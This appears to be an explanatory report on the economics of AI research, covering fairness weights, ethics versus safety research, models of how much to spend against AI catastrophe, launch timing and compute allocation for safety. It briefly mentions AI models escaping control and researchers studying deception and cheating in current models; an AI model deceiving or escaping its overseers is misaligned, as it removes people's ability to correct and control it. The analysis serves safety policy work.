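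Governments have used exponents above that line, which would favour the fairness project here. The British Treasury's appraisal guidance has used 1.3, and American guidance from 2023, since withdrawn, used 1.4. But the choice of exponent is partly an ethical judgement, so better data can't settle it completely.

Income weights can also work against fairness research. At an exponent of 1.5, a $100 loss to someone on $160,000 counts as only $35. A project that protects well-paid women from biased promotion software would therefore score lower with weights than without them, even though the discrimination is the same.

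### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists would fund whichever project has the larger total gain and use taxes to distribute that gain. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made the best-known version of this argument, about legal rules, in 1994. Redistributing from rich to poor gives people somewhat less reason to earn, whether it is done through taxes or legal rules. Choosing a less productive rule also reduces the total gain, so taxes can help the poor as much with less loss. The same reasoning would apply to choosing a less productive research project.

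The example supports them if the payment happens. A $20 tax on each office worker would leave those workers with $4 million and give the borrowers $1 million. At an exponent of 1.5, the weighted total is $4 million + $8 million = $12 million, compared with $8 million for the fairness project. Without the payment, the capability project's total is only $5 million. A funder who uses these weights should choose the capability project only if the chance of payment is above about 43 percent.

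Critics reply that governments rarely pay such compensation. Income tax depends on what people earn, so it treats a wrongly rejected borrower the same as a neighbour on the same income who got the loan. The rejected borrower may not know the system made a mistake. She may also live in a different country from the people who gained, so that no single government taxes both. Defenders of the tax approach can answer that poor people need only come out ahead over many decisions, but that still requires governments to adjust taxes as the gains from AI arrive.

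The other reply is that discrimination may be a wrong that money doesn't repair. An employer who rejects someone because of her race has wronged her even if a cheque later covers her lost wages. On this view, an acceptable system must avoid discrimination, whatever the total gains. But this doesn't fully settle how to divide research effort, since a funder still has to decide how many people should look for discrimination and in which systems.

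Frontier developers already set conditions of this kind for some dangers. Their safety frameworks require extra safeguards once a model has certain capabilities, such as the ability to help make biological weapons. Silva and Oduro point out that most of these frameworks set no such threshold for discrimination. The two exceptions they name are the chipmaker NVIDIA, which requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale", and the AI company Cohere, which includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms it covers.

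### What researchers say their work is for

If researchers regularly considered who might lose from their work, funders would have less need to correct for unequal harms. The best-known evidence that researchers didn't is *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), for which Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of the 100 most-cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

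The team labelled each of more than 3,500 sentences by hand with the values it promoted. They started from seven ethical principles and user rights, and added values as they found them. They also rated how well each paper connected its project to a need in society and how much it discussed possible harm. Two people rated 40 percent of the papers, and their agreement on these two ratings was substantial.

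Of the 100 papers, 68 didn't mention any societal need. Another 17 named one without explaining the connection, 11 explained it to some extent, and 4 explained it rigorously. Only one paper discussed possible harm, and one more mentioned it. None mentioned justice, while 96 promoted performance.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the newest papers in the sample are from 2019 and conferences have since begun asking authors to write about the effects of their work. Highly cited papers also differ from typical ones, and Birhane and colleagues chose them for their influence on the field, not as a representative sample. If a paper doesn't mention harm, that is only weak evidence that the work is harmful, especially if the paper proves a general theorem.

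A later study covers far more papers but measures something different. In *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary*, Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko (2025) used language models to analyse 101,919 papers posted online between 2014 and 2024. They found that 12 percent had a main research question about society, with no clear trend over time. They counted questions about useful applications, such as health care, as well as harms, so the share focused on harm must be smaller.

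Markus and colleagues also found that teams of only computer scientists and engineers wrote 49 percent of the sentences about society in 2014 and 71 percent in 2024. The share from teams that included social scientists or humanities scholars, but no natural scientists, fell from 26 to 4 percent. This could matter for unequal harms if those scholars notice effects that engineers miss, but Markus and colleagues didn't test whether they do.

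*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the hand-labelled study to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. It found that abstracts in AI-related fields increasingly mentioned seven of the ten values it tracked. But it doesn't report what share of papers discussed harm, so we can't use it to update the earlier figure of one in a hundred.

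Discussing harm also doesn't necessarily change the research. At ICLR, reviewers can flag a submission for ethical concerns. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) traced 446 flagged papers that the conference rejected or the authors withdrew, and which later reappeared elsewhere. In 217 cases, the authors made no visible change related to the concern, and in another 153 they mainly changed the wording. In only 76 cases, or 17 percent, did they change the methods or procedures in question, such as by removing details that identified people.

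The sample leaves out accepted papers, as well as projects that authors abandoned after a flag, so it may understate the effect of ethics review. Some flags may also have been mistaken. In most of the 25 review histories that Nishi and colleagues read closely, only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern. Still, a reviewer who objects after the authors have collected their data and run their experiments has little chance of changing the project.

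### Research that replaces workers

Unequal harm can also come from AI that works as intended. In *The Wrong Kind of AI?* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that too much AI research aims to automate existing tasks and too little aims to create new tasks for people. Automation lowers the demand for workers in the tasks it takes over, though it can raise demand elsewhere by making production cheaper. When the savings are small, overall demand for workers falls.

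Suppose a company pays a worker $20 an hour and can replace her with software that costs $19. The company gains $1 an hour. If her next-best job pays $14, and that wage reflects what she produces there, she loses $6. Society loses $5 an hour, because it spends $19 on software to free up labour worth $14. Distributional weights would make the loss larger if she is poorer than the company's owners.

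Acemoglu and Restrepo think several forces push research toward automation. American taxes favour spending on equipment and software over wages, and the large technology companies that lead AI research have built their businesses around automation. They suggest education and health care as areas where AI could give people new and better-paid work instead.

The main criticism is that nobody can reliably sort research into these two kinds in advance. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can expand what others can do. For instance, navigation software made taxi drivers' knowledge of the streets less valuable, but it let many people without that knowledge drive for a living. A funder who had rejected the software because it replaced a skill would have protected existing drivers but kept out the newcomers, who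 may have been poorer.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also draw much of their evidence from earlier automation and the slow growth in demand for American workers. This evidence makes a research bias toward automation plausible, but it doesn't measure how much current AI research is aimed at replacing people.

### Whether safety research displaces ethics research

Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship among 4,564 people with at least two safety or ethics papers, and found that 83 percent of the links joined authors in the same category. When they shuffled the labels at random, they got significantly less clustering.

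Other results from the same network suggest a weaker divide. About half of these authors had keywords from both fields in their papers. A chain of five or fewer co-authorships connected 16.9 percent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, below the 21.5 percent expected if the labels were assigned at random. But such a chain connected only 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors. Ethics researchers are therefore poorly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

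Two groups can also work separately while both grow, so separation doesn't imply displacement. For example, papers focused on race grew about as fast as the rest of ethics research while safety research boomed. Silva and Oduro found 17 such papers in 2020 and 69 in 2025, and they made up between 5 and 7 percent of ethics papers every year.

To tell whether safety work has displaced ethics work, researchers would need to find out what the new safety effort replaced, which publication counts alone can't show. They could follow people who moved into safety and record whether they came from ethics, from capability research or from outside AI. They could also compare universities that narrowly won a large safety grant with those that narrowly missed one. A subsequent fall in ethics hiring at the winners relative to the others would be good evidence of displacement. A funder's records could show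 whether a new safety programme came out of its ethics budget or added to the total.

Expanding safety research can be worthwhile even if it draws some effort away from ethics research. Suppose the last unit of effort is worth 1 to society in capability research, 3 in safety and 4 in ethics. If a fraction *d* of any new safety effort comes from ethics and the rest comes from capability, each new unit gains 3 and gives up 4*d* + (1 − *d*) = 1 + 3*d*. Society benefits as long as *d* is below two thirds. Someone who values ethics research more than safety research could therefore still support expanding safety, provided that more than a third of the added effort came from capability.

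## How much society should give up to lower catastrophic risk

Governments put a price on small risks of death when they decide whether a road barrier or a pollution rule is worth its cost. Economists have applied the same method to the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI, and they usually find that reducing it is worth far more than is currently spent on safety.

### The price of a 1 percent risk

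The method starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the total people will pay for small cuts in their risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of about $10 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts with a simple calculation that values a life at $10 million. Removing a 1 percent chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Because the spending would protect all their remaining years, people could spread it over 20 years, at $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of GDP per person.

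This is the most people would pay to remove the whole risk, but real spending would remove only part of it. Jones's 1 percent is low compared with AI researchers' estimates. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

Jones also notes that the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which he describes as a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. He accepts that nobody has shown this was the right amount, so the example shows only that societies will make sacrifices on this scale.

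### Jones's model of spending

In the full model, a society with income *y* chooses how much to spend on reducing the risk, *x*, and consumes the rest, *c*. A single catastrophe may happen at the end of a period, ten years in the baseline. The society maximizes

*u*(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(*x*) is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of life afterwards, and β discounts that value because it comes later. At the best level of spending,

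*u*′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*

The left side is the satisfaction lost by consuming one dollar less. The right side is the extra chance of survival that dollar buys, multiplied by the value of surviving.

Jones assumes that spending reduces risk according to

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−α*x*</sup>

The risk is δ<sub>0</sub> with no spending, and φ is the fraction of it that spending can remove. Jones sets α by choosing how much of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a year's GDP on it. In the baseline, δ<sub>0</sub> is 1 percent, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.

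The best choice is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years. This totals 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. The table changes one assumption at a time. Jones gives or directly implies all the results except those marked with an asterisk, which come from solving his equation with other values.

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Optimal spending, share of GDP a year |
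|---|---|---|---|
| All at baseline | – | – | 15.8% |
| Probability of catastrophe without spending | 1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| | | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| | | 2% | 23.2% |
| Fraction of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| | | 20% | 5.9% |
| | | 80% | 20.8% |
| Removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 10% | 0 |
| | | 20% | 7.2% |
| | | 80% | 12.5% |
| | | 99% | 6.9%* |
| Annual discount rate | 1% | 0% | 16.9%* |
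| | | 3% | 13.6%* |
| | | 5% | 11.4%* |
| Future people counted | None | As many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Discounting has little effect on optimal spending because the danger is only ten years away and the calculation keeps the value of a life at $10 million. Concern for future generations matters much more. Optimal spending first rises and then falls as money becomes more effective, so a small budget can be right either because safety work achieves almost nothing or because it solves most of the problem cheaply.

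Spending nothing is optimal when even the first dollar removes less than a dollar's worth of risk. Jones approximates this condition by multiplying three numbers: the fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, the number of years available, and the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. If the product is below 1, spending nothing is optimal. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is optimal, but with a catastrophe risk of 0.1 percent it falls to 0.3.

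To allow for uncertainty, Jones drew 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of cases and zero in 33 percent. When he raised the upper limit on the initial risk to 10 percent, average optimal spending rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the share of cases with zero spending fell to 13 percent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't measure the probability that safety spending is worthwhile.

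The least certain assumption is how much spending lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. The baseline uses a quite pessimistic estimate for modest budgets, in which spending 1 percent of American GDP for ten years costs about $2.9 trillion and lowers the risk only from 1 percent to 0.97 percent. If the first few billion dollars of safety research lower the risk by much more than that, society could get most of the benefit for far less than 15.8 percent of GDP.

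Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that he couldn't say exactly how much society should spend, but that it was far more than is being spent now. His model supports this if the spending is at least fairly effective and the risk isn't tiny. The model also assumes that society acts together. Someone deciding alone would pay almost nothing, because their money would protect everybody but barely change their own risk.

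### Why the value of extra wealth decides how much risk to accept

The spending model assumes that AI will be developed. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; final version 2024) examines whether a society should use a risky AI at all. In the paper's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

One more year of AI is worth the risk as long as

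δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*

Here *g* is the growth rate, δ is the annual risk, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of yearly consumption. For an average American, *v* is about 6. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, the society should stop using AI once *v* reaches 10% / 1% = 10. If the annual risk is 2 percent, the limit is 5, and the society should never start because *v* is already above that.

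How quickly *v* reaches 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which is how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. The society then uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, the society stops using AI after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent.

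The difference arises because satisfaction has an upper limit when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, an average American's satisfaction is 6 on Jones's scale, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Few people with such preferences would risk their lives for that gain.

In the second version, society accepts or rejects a single risk. The table gives the highest acceptable probability of extinction.

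| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Longer lives change the answer so much because the ceiling doesn't apply to them. Halving the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and the second century of life is worth about as much as the first. The gain and the risk are then both measured in years of life.

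Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoff for acceptable risk. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, reducing the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points lowers the cutoff from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lives stay the same length. If AI also halves the death rate, the same reduction raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 percent, because many future people would live longer too.

That 91 percent is based on a choice between taking the risk now and never using AI. Jones says that society could first lower the risk by investing in safety or delaying AI. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added the option of a pause. After a 2025 correction to the code, the results showed that pausing is optimal under some assumptions. Jones also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many people would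 consider the chance of extinction worse.

### Why richer societies may shift research towards safety

The same curvature affects which research a growing economy should do. With γ at 2, doubling an average American's consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times consumption. Because consumption has also doubled, a year of life is worth more than four times as much in dollars. Saving lives then becomes a better use of researchers than producing more goods.

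In Jones's *Life and Growth* (2016), as Gan summarises it, researchers can work on ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives. If the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, the best policy shifts researchers towards saving lives as society grows richer. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), this pattern seems consistent with the data.

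Aschenbrenner (2020) applied the idea to existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In his model, scientists improve either consumption or safety, and the risk grows with consumption and shrinks with safety effort. Society may pass through a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but isn't yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Risk rises, then falls, a pattern called an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth increases the risk in the short run but can improve the chance of long-run survival by ending this period sooner.

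Later versions, written with Philip Trammell, replace the stock of safety technology with a policy choice. According to Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the hazard in that version is proportional to

*C*<sup>ε</sup> × *x*<sup>β</sup>

*C* is consumption, and *x* is now the share of output that society consumes rather than gives up for safety. If ε is 1 and β is 5, doubling consumption doubles the hazard if the consumed share stays the same, but lowering that share from 100 to 87 percent keeps the hazard constant. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024) explain in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress encourages society to give up more for safety, because it makes extra consumption less valuable and the future more valuable.

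The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), focuses on a simpler reason for speed, that standing still isn't safe if dangerous technology already exists. Suppose a society needs 20 years to pass through a dangerous stage. Existing weapons add 0.5 percentage points of risk a year, or 10 points in all, and risky new experiments add another 5.

At twice the speed, the stage lasts ten years and existing weapons add only 5 points. If the same experiments happen sooner, they still add 5, so the total falls from 15 to 10. But if rushing makes each experiment twice as dangerous, the experiments add 10 and the total stays at 15. If the danger of each experiment is proportional to speed, the total is lowest at about 1.4 times the original speed. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes the paper's general result that the safest growth rate is above zero as long as existing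 technology poses any risk.

The safest speed can be above zero and still be very slow. If existing weapons added only 0.01 points a year in the example, the safest speed would fall to a fifth of its original value. The argument for speed is therefore strong for someone who worries mainly about nuclear war or engineered diseases, but weak for someone who thinks AI itself creates most of the danger.

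Faster growth may also fail to bring safety. Aschenbrenner found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research soon yields diminishing returns. Growiec and Prettner note that poor coordination could stop society from making the necessary sacrifices, which is a serious problem if AI companies are racing. *Summary: High risk, low reward* reports that the philosopher David Thorstad found the Kuznets curve unconvincing as an argument that risk will eventually become low.

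None of this supports moving researchers from safety to capability. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for sector-neutral acceleration, which speeds up dangerous and protective technology alike. Moving researchers to capability would speed up dangerous technology and slow protective technology.

### The cost of delay

If advanced AI could cure diseases and slow ageing, delaying it would let people die who could have been saved. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest case for taking these deaths seriously. Because about 170,000 people already die every day, he compares launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a fatal illness.

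He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If a launch succeeds, their death rate falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives them about 1,400 years. With a probability *p* that the launch kills everyone, launching immediately raises life expectancy compared with never launching if

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *p* below 97 percent.

The 97 percent limit is much less robust than the concern behind it. If the calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assumes only 20 extra years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent. Even with 1,400 extra years, discounting future years at 3 percent lowers it to about 44 percent.

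More importantly, society can also launch later. Bostrom lets safety work reduce the risk at a rate *r* while people continue to die at a rate *m*<sub>0</sub>, which falls to *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful launch. His formula implies that society should wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*)

Starting from a 50 percent risk, society would wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19 percent if safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. If safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year, society would wait only 3.9 years and launch at a risk of about 3 percent.

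Faster safety progress therefore saves lives by shortening the wait for superintelligence and by making its launch safer. Someone who cares only about the harm from delay has good reason to fund more safety research, unless it takes so many people from capability research that superintelligence arrives much later.

Bostrom deliberately leaves out people not yet born. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the highest risk at which an immediate launch is worthwhile falls from 19 to 10 percent if future generations count as much as everyone alive would after a successful launch, and to 2 percent if they count ten times as much. In an earlier timing model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder also found that humanity could rationally gamble on risks of a few percent, and that selfish people should accept higher risks.

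Adding up years of life also ignores how those years are distributed among people. Bostrom notes that *p* can stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, the 97 percent rule would allow a launch that was certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, as long as the others lived for 1,400 years. Most people would reject this, and Bostrom accepts that few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says the interests of existing people may be one component of a fuller moral view.

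Delay also harms some people more than others. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and less time left to wait. Häggström, who was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, judges the risk differently. He writes that AI could kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for rushing abhorrent in present circumstances.

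A more detailed version of Bostrom's model assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system. Under that assumption, the best plan is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This makes the timing of safety work as important as the total amount, though a developer can pause only if its rivals allow it. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

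### Learning by waiting or by using

A pause is more valuable if society learns about harms during it, but economists disagree about whether learning favours slow adoption. According to Gan, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time, while Joshua Gans (2025) finds that learning generally favours faster adoption when society learns by using the technology. Jones adds that the case for delay in Acemoglu and Lensman's model depends on harms being hard to reverse.

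Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing $10 billion a year for ten years, and a 20 percent chance of causing a $200 billion loss. Adopting it now is worth 80 − 40 = $40 billion on average. If researchers could find out whether it is safe by studying it for a year, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 90 = $72 billion.

If people can discover the harm only by using the technology, they learn nothing by waiting. A one-year trial at 5 percent of full scale would then be worth about $70 billion, because it would reveal the harm while causing only 5 percent of the loss. But if even a small trial could cause the entire loss, the trial would be worth only $32 billion, less than the value of adopting the technology fully at once.

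Gans's argument therefore fits harms such as invented facts or biased loan decisions, which developers can observe in limited use and then fix. It fits loss of control over an AI system much less well, because the first clear evidence could come too late for developers to fix the problem.

### Optimal spending is not the optimal share of research

Even if Jones's estimate were exactly right, it wouldn't show how to divide AI research. The spending he estimates includes anything that lowers the risk, such as better security or defences against engineered diseases. Suppose society should spend $300 billion a year on such measures, $30 billion of it on safety research. That $30 billion would be 10 percent of the combined spending on safety and capability research if capability research costs $270 billion, but 30 percent if it costs $70 billion.

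Funding can also grow faster than the number of people able to use it. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, or nearly $500 million for each of the roughly 600 technical safety specialists in McAleese's estimate for 2025. Much of that money would have to go to training, equipment and protective measures outside AI research. A sudden increase could also be far less effective than a gradual one.

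The spending model also leaves out capability research. Society pays for safety by consuming less, and the initial risk stays the same however fast AI develops. Pigou's condition for the division of research instead compares the last dollar spent on safety research with the last dollar spent on capability research. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. Such a tax would fund safety research and make capability research more expensive, so it could change the division much more than raising the same sum from consumers would.

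## Which use of compute should give way to safety research

A frontier developer that wants more compute for safety can take it from serving customers or from capability research. Which choice harms society less depends largely on how much customers lose when better models arrive late.

### Proposals that set the split directly

The simplest proposal is Bengio and colleagues' target of spending at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Gan cites this target without giving a calculation behind it. Pigou's condition gives no reason to expect the same share to be best for every company in every year.

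In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested two minimum shares of compute for American developers, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which leaves 5 percent for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent it all on capability. It would rise to something like 25 percent once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress. The 25 percent is therefore a goal to approach by trial and error rather than an estimate of the optimum.

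In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asks for more time before models reach critical capabilities. He believes "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to advance alignment. His reason is that researchers can now study deception, cheating and cyberattacks directly in current models, which they couldn't do in 2023. This is a good reason to expect extra time to be useful, but it doesn't show that a year or two is the right amount. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would also spend the time on interpretability, testing and more reliable operations.

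Anthropic has since tried this on a small scale. In November 2026 it delayed the first stage of training its latest model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, monitoring and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees were moving too. Smaller experiments continued. Capability research gave way to safety here, and Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* offers a way to work out when that is better than serving customers less.

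### How the model works

Gan models one developer during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed the period lasts 18 months, with 50 percent of compute going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to serving customers. The developer's total compute doubles every six months, so even a constant share provides more compute over time.

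The hazard has two parts. State risk builds up for every month that a model of a given capability exists, because each month gives it new chances to escape control. Step risk comes from each gain in capability, however quickly the developer makes it. Slower progress therefore adds state risk but leaves step risk the same. At any moment, the hazard is

(state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e<sup>−*S*</sup>

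*S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves all later hazard, so knowledge gained early protects for longer.

Half of the original safety learning needs no dedicated compute, since a developer learns something just by studying the models it has released. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute that goes to safety, *s*. Each month adds

0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(*s* / 5%))

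to *S*. With *s* at 5 percent, *S* reaches 1.55 after 18 months, which cuts the hazard to 21 percent of what it would be with no safety knowledge. With *s* at 14.8 percent, *S* reaches 2.11 and the hazard falls to 12 percent. Almost three times the compute thus produces only 36 percent more learning, but that is enough to reduce the final hazard by more than 40 percent.

The regulator minimises the probability of catastrophe subject to a deadline and a service budget. The deadline limits delays to 12 months, and the service budget limits customers' losses to 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during a full-speed takeoff.

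The value customers get also grows with the square root of their compute. Cutting their share from 45 to 35.2 percent takes away 22 percent of their compute but only 11.5 percent of the value, because they give up the least useful tasks first. This uses the whole service budget and raises safety's share to 14.8 percent. The change lowers the probability of catastrophe from the 75 percent Gan assumes at full speed to 57.7 percent.

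The same safety budget lowers the probability of catastrophe more if it is spent early. If safety gets 25.8 percent of compute until capability is 30 percent of the way to the endpoint, and 5 percent after that, the probability falls to 52.1 percent. A twelve-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reaches 5 percent at the halfway point lowers it only slightly more, to 51.0 percent. Early safety work also takes less away from customers, who lose access to fewer chips and weaker models than they would later.

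The case for early spending depends on how productive safety research becomes. In the baseline, stronger models make capability research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff, but safety research doesn't speed up at all. The AI Futures Project thinks time late in the takeoff is more valuable, partly because smarter AI systems can help with alignment.

In Gan's model, it could make sense to raise safety's share relative to customers' over time only if safety research became more than 3.2 times as productive during the takeoff. A tenfold rise, like the one for capability research, would exceed that minimum but might still not be enough. So if AI agents come to do most safety research, the benefit of spending early is less certain than the fall to 51.0 percent suggests.

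### Why customers and capability research cost different amounts

If the compute for safety research comes from customers, they get less compute during the takeoff, but every new capability arrives on time. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their compute but wait longer for better models. They also wait longer for the end of the takeoff, when the developer no longer needs chips for capability research and may be able to use them to serve customers.

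Slower capability research also affects the hazard directly. It gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each dangerous capability arrives, but it also keeps the developer at each level of danger for longer. In the baseline the first effect is larger, so moving compute to safety research from capability research cuts the hazard by 25 percent more than moving the same amount from serving customers. Each percentage point of compute moved from capability research delays the end of the takeoff by only about three days.

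The table shows the effect, calculated from Gan's results, of raising safety's share of compute by one percentage point from 14.8 percent. Services lost are given as a percentage of the full-speed total for the takeoff.

| Source of the compute | Services lost | Cut in cumulative hazard | Cut per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.26% | 0.033 | 0.026 |
| Capability research, if customers can later use all the freed chips | 2.11% | 0.041 | 0.019 |
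| Capability research, if customers can later use none of them | 1.18% | 0.041 | 0.035 |

If customers can use all the freed chips, delay deprives them of something valuable, so serving them less during the takeoff does less harm than slowing capability research. If they can use none of the chips, delay does much less harm, and it is better to take the compute from capability research. The chips may be unsuitable for customers if, for example, the developer built a data centre for training and no longer has models to train.

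Taking compute from either source loses the same value when customers' share after the takeoff is 63.5 percent, which Gan calls the funding threshold. Raising their share from 35.2 to 63.5 percent increases the value of services by √(63.5/35.2) − 1, or 34 percent. If finishing brings a gain larger than 34 percent, taking compute from customers loses less value. In the baseline, their share after the takeoff would be 95 percent if they could use all the freed chips and 45 percent if they could use none, so customers are the better source in the first case but not in the second.

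Taking compute from the wrong use matters less than doing safety work at the wrong time, at least with this service budget. Even if customers can use none of the freed chips, allowing cuts to capability research improves the twelve-stage schedule only from 51.0 to 50.1 percent, while moving safety work earlier improves the result by almost seven points.

### What reverses the answer

Under some other plausible assumptions, the answer is the same whatever happens to the freed chips. In the table, "either" means that the answer still depends on how many of those chips customers can use.

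| Change to the baseline | Funding threshold | Cheaper source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | Either |
| Capability research has 65% of compute | 97.4% | Capability research |
| Capability research has 35% of compute | 46.6% | Customers |
| Extra compute loses value to customers faster | 239.9% | Capability research |
| Extra compute loses value to customers more slowly | 42.9% | Customers |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116.0% | Capability research |
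| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% | Customers |
| Service budget is 34.5% | 106.5% | Capability research |

Capability research has diminishing returns to compute, so a developer that already devotes a large share of its compute to it loses less speed by giving up one percentage point. When that share is above 64 percent, taking compute for safety research from capability research always sacrifices less than taking it from customers, and the reverse is always true below 42 percent.

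Gan concludes that Anthropic should take the compute from capability research, because at least 73 percent of its compute spending in early 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and safety work, which account for about 7 and 4 percentage points. Subtracting them leaves 62 percent, just below the threshold. The share for capability research could be lower, because the 62 percent includes Anthropic's own everyday use of Claude, or higher, because the estimate for free users may be too high. It is therefore impossible to tell from the accounts whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

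Evidence about customers points more clearly to taking compute from capability research. The fourth and fifth rows raise service quantity to the powers 0.25 and 0.75 instead of taking its square root. To choose between such values, Gan cites estimates that a 1 percent fall in the price of using language models raises use by only slightly more than 1 percent in the short run. If prices reflect the value of the last unit, the baseline's square root would imply a rise of 2 percent, and the smaller rise means that customers' extra use loses value very quickly. But customers may find more uses over several years, so short-run estimates could exaggerate how much they lose when a developer rations their compute.

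A larger safety programme also strengthens the case for taking compute from capability research rather than from customers. As customers give up more compute, they have to drop more valuable tasks, while the loss from slowing capability research doesn't grow in the same way. Once the service budget exceeds about 30 percent, taking compute from capability research loses less value, even if customers could later use every freed chip.

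If safety research is unproductive, however, slowing down gives the developer little new safety knowledge but still prolongs the danger. At a tenth of the baseline productivity, customers are the better source of compute even if they can use none of the freed chips.

Capability spillovers, which occur when safety work also makes systems more capable, mainly change how much safety work the regulator can fit within a given service budget. Gan doesn't show that they reverse the choice between taking compute from customers and taking it from capability research. In the cases with spillovers, a unit of safety compute advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability compute. The takeoff then ends sooner and customers lose less, so the same budget could cover more safety work.

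A regulator who sets a fixed share without knowing about the spillover would therefore set it too low. With a service budget of 11.5 percent, this could raise the probability of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points. When there is no spillover, not knowing how productive safety research is raises that probability by at most 0.15 points in the cases Gan tested. So before fixing a share, it may be more useful to measure spillovers than how productive safety research is, although the test covered only 13 sets of assumptions.

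### How far to trust the numbers

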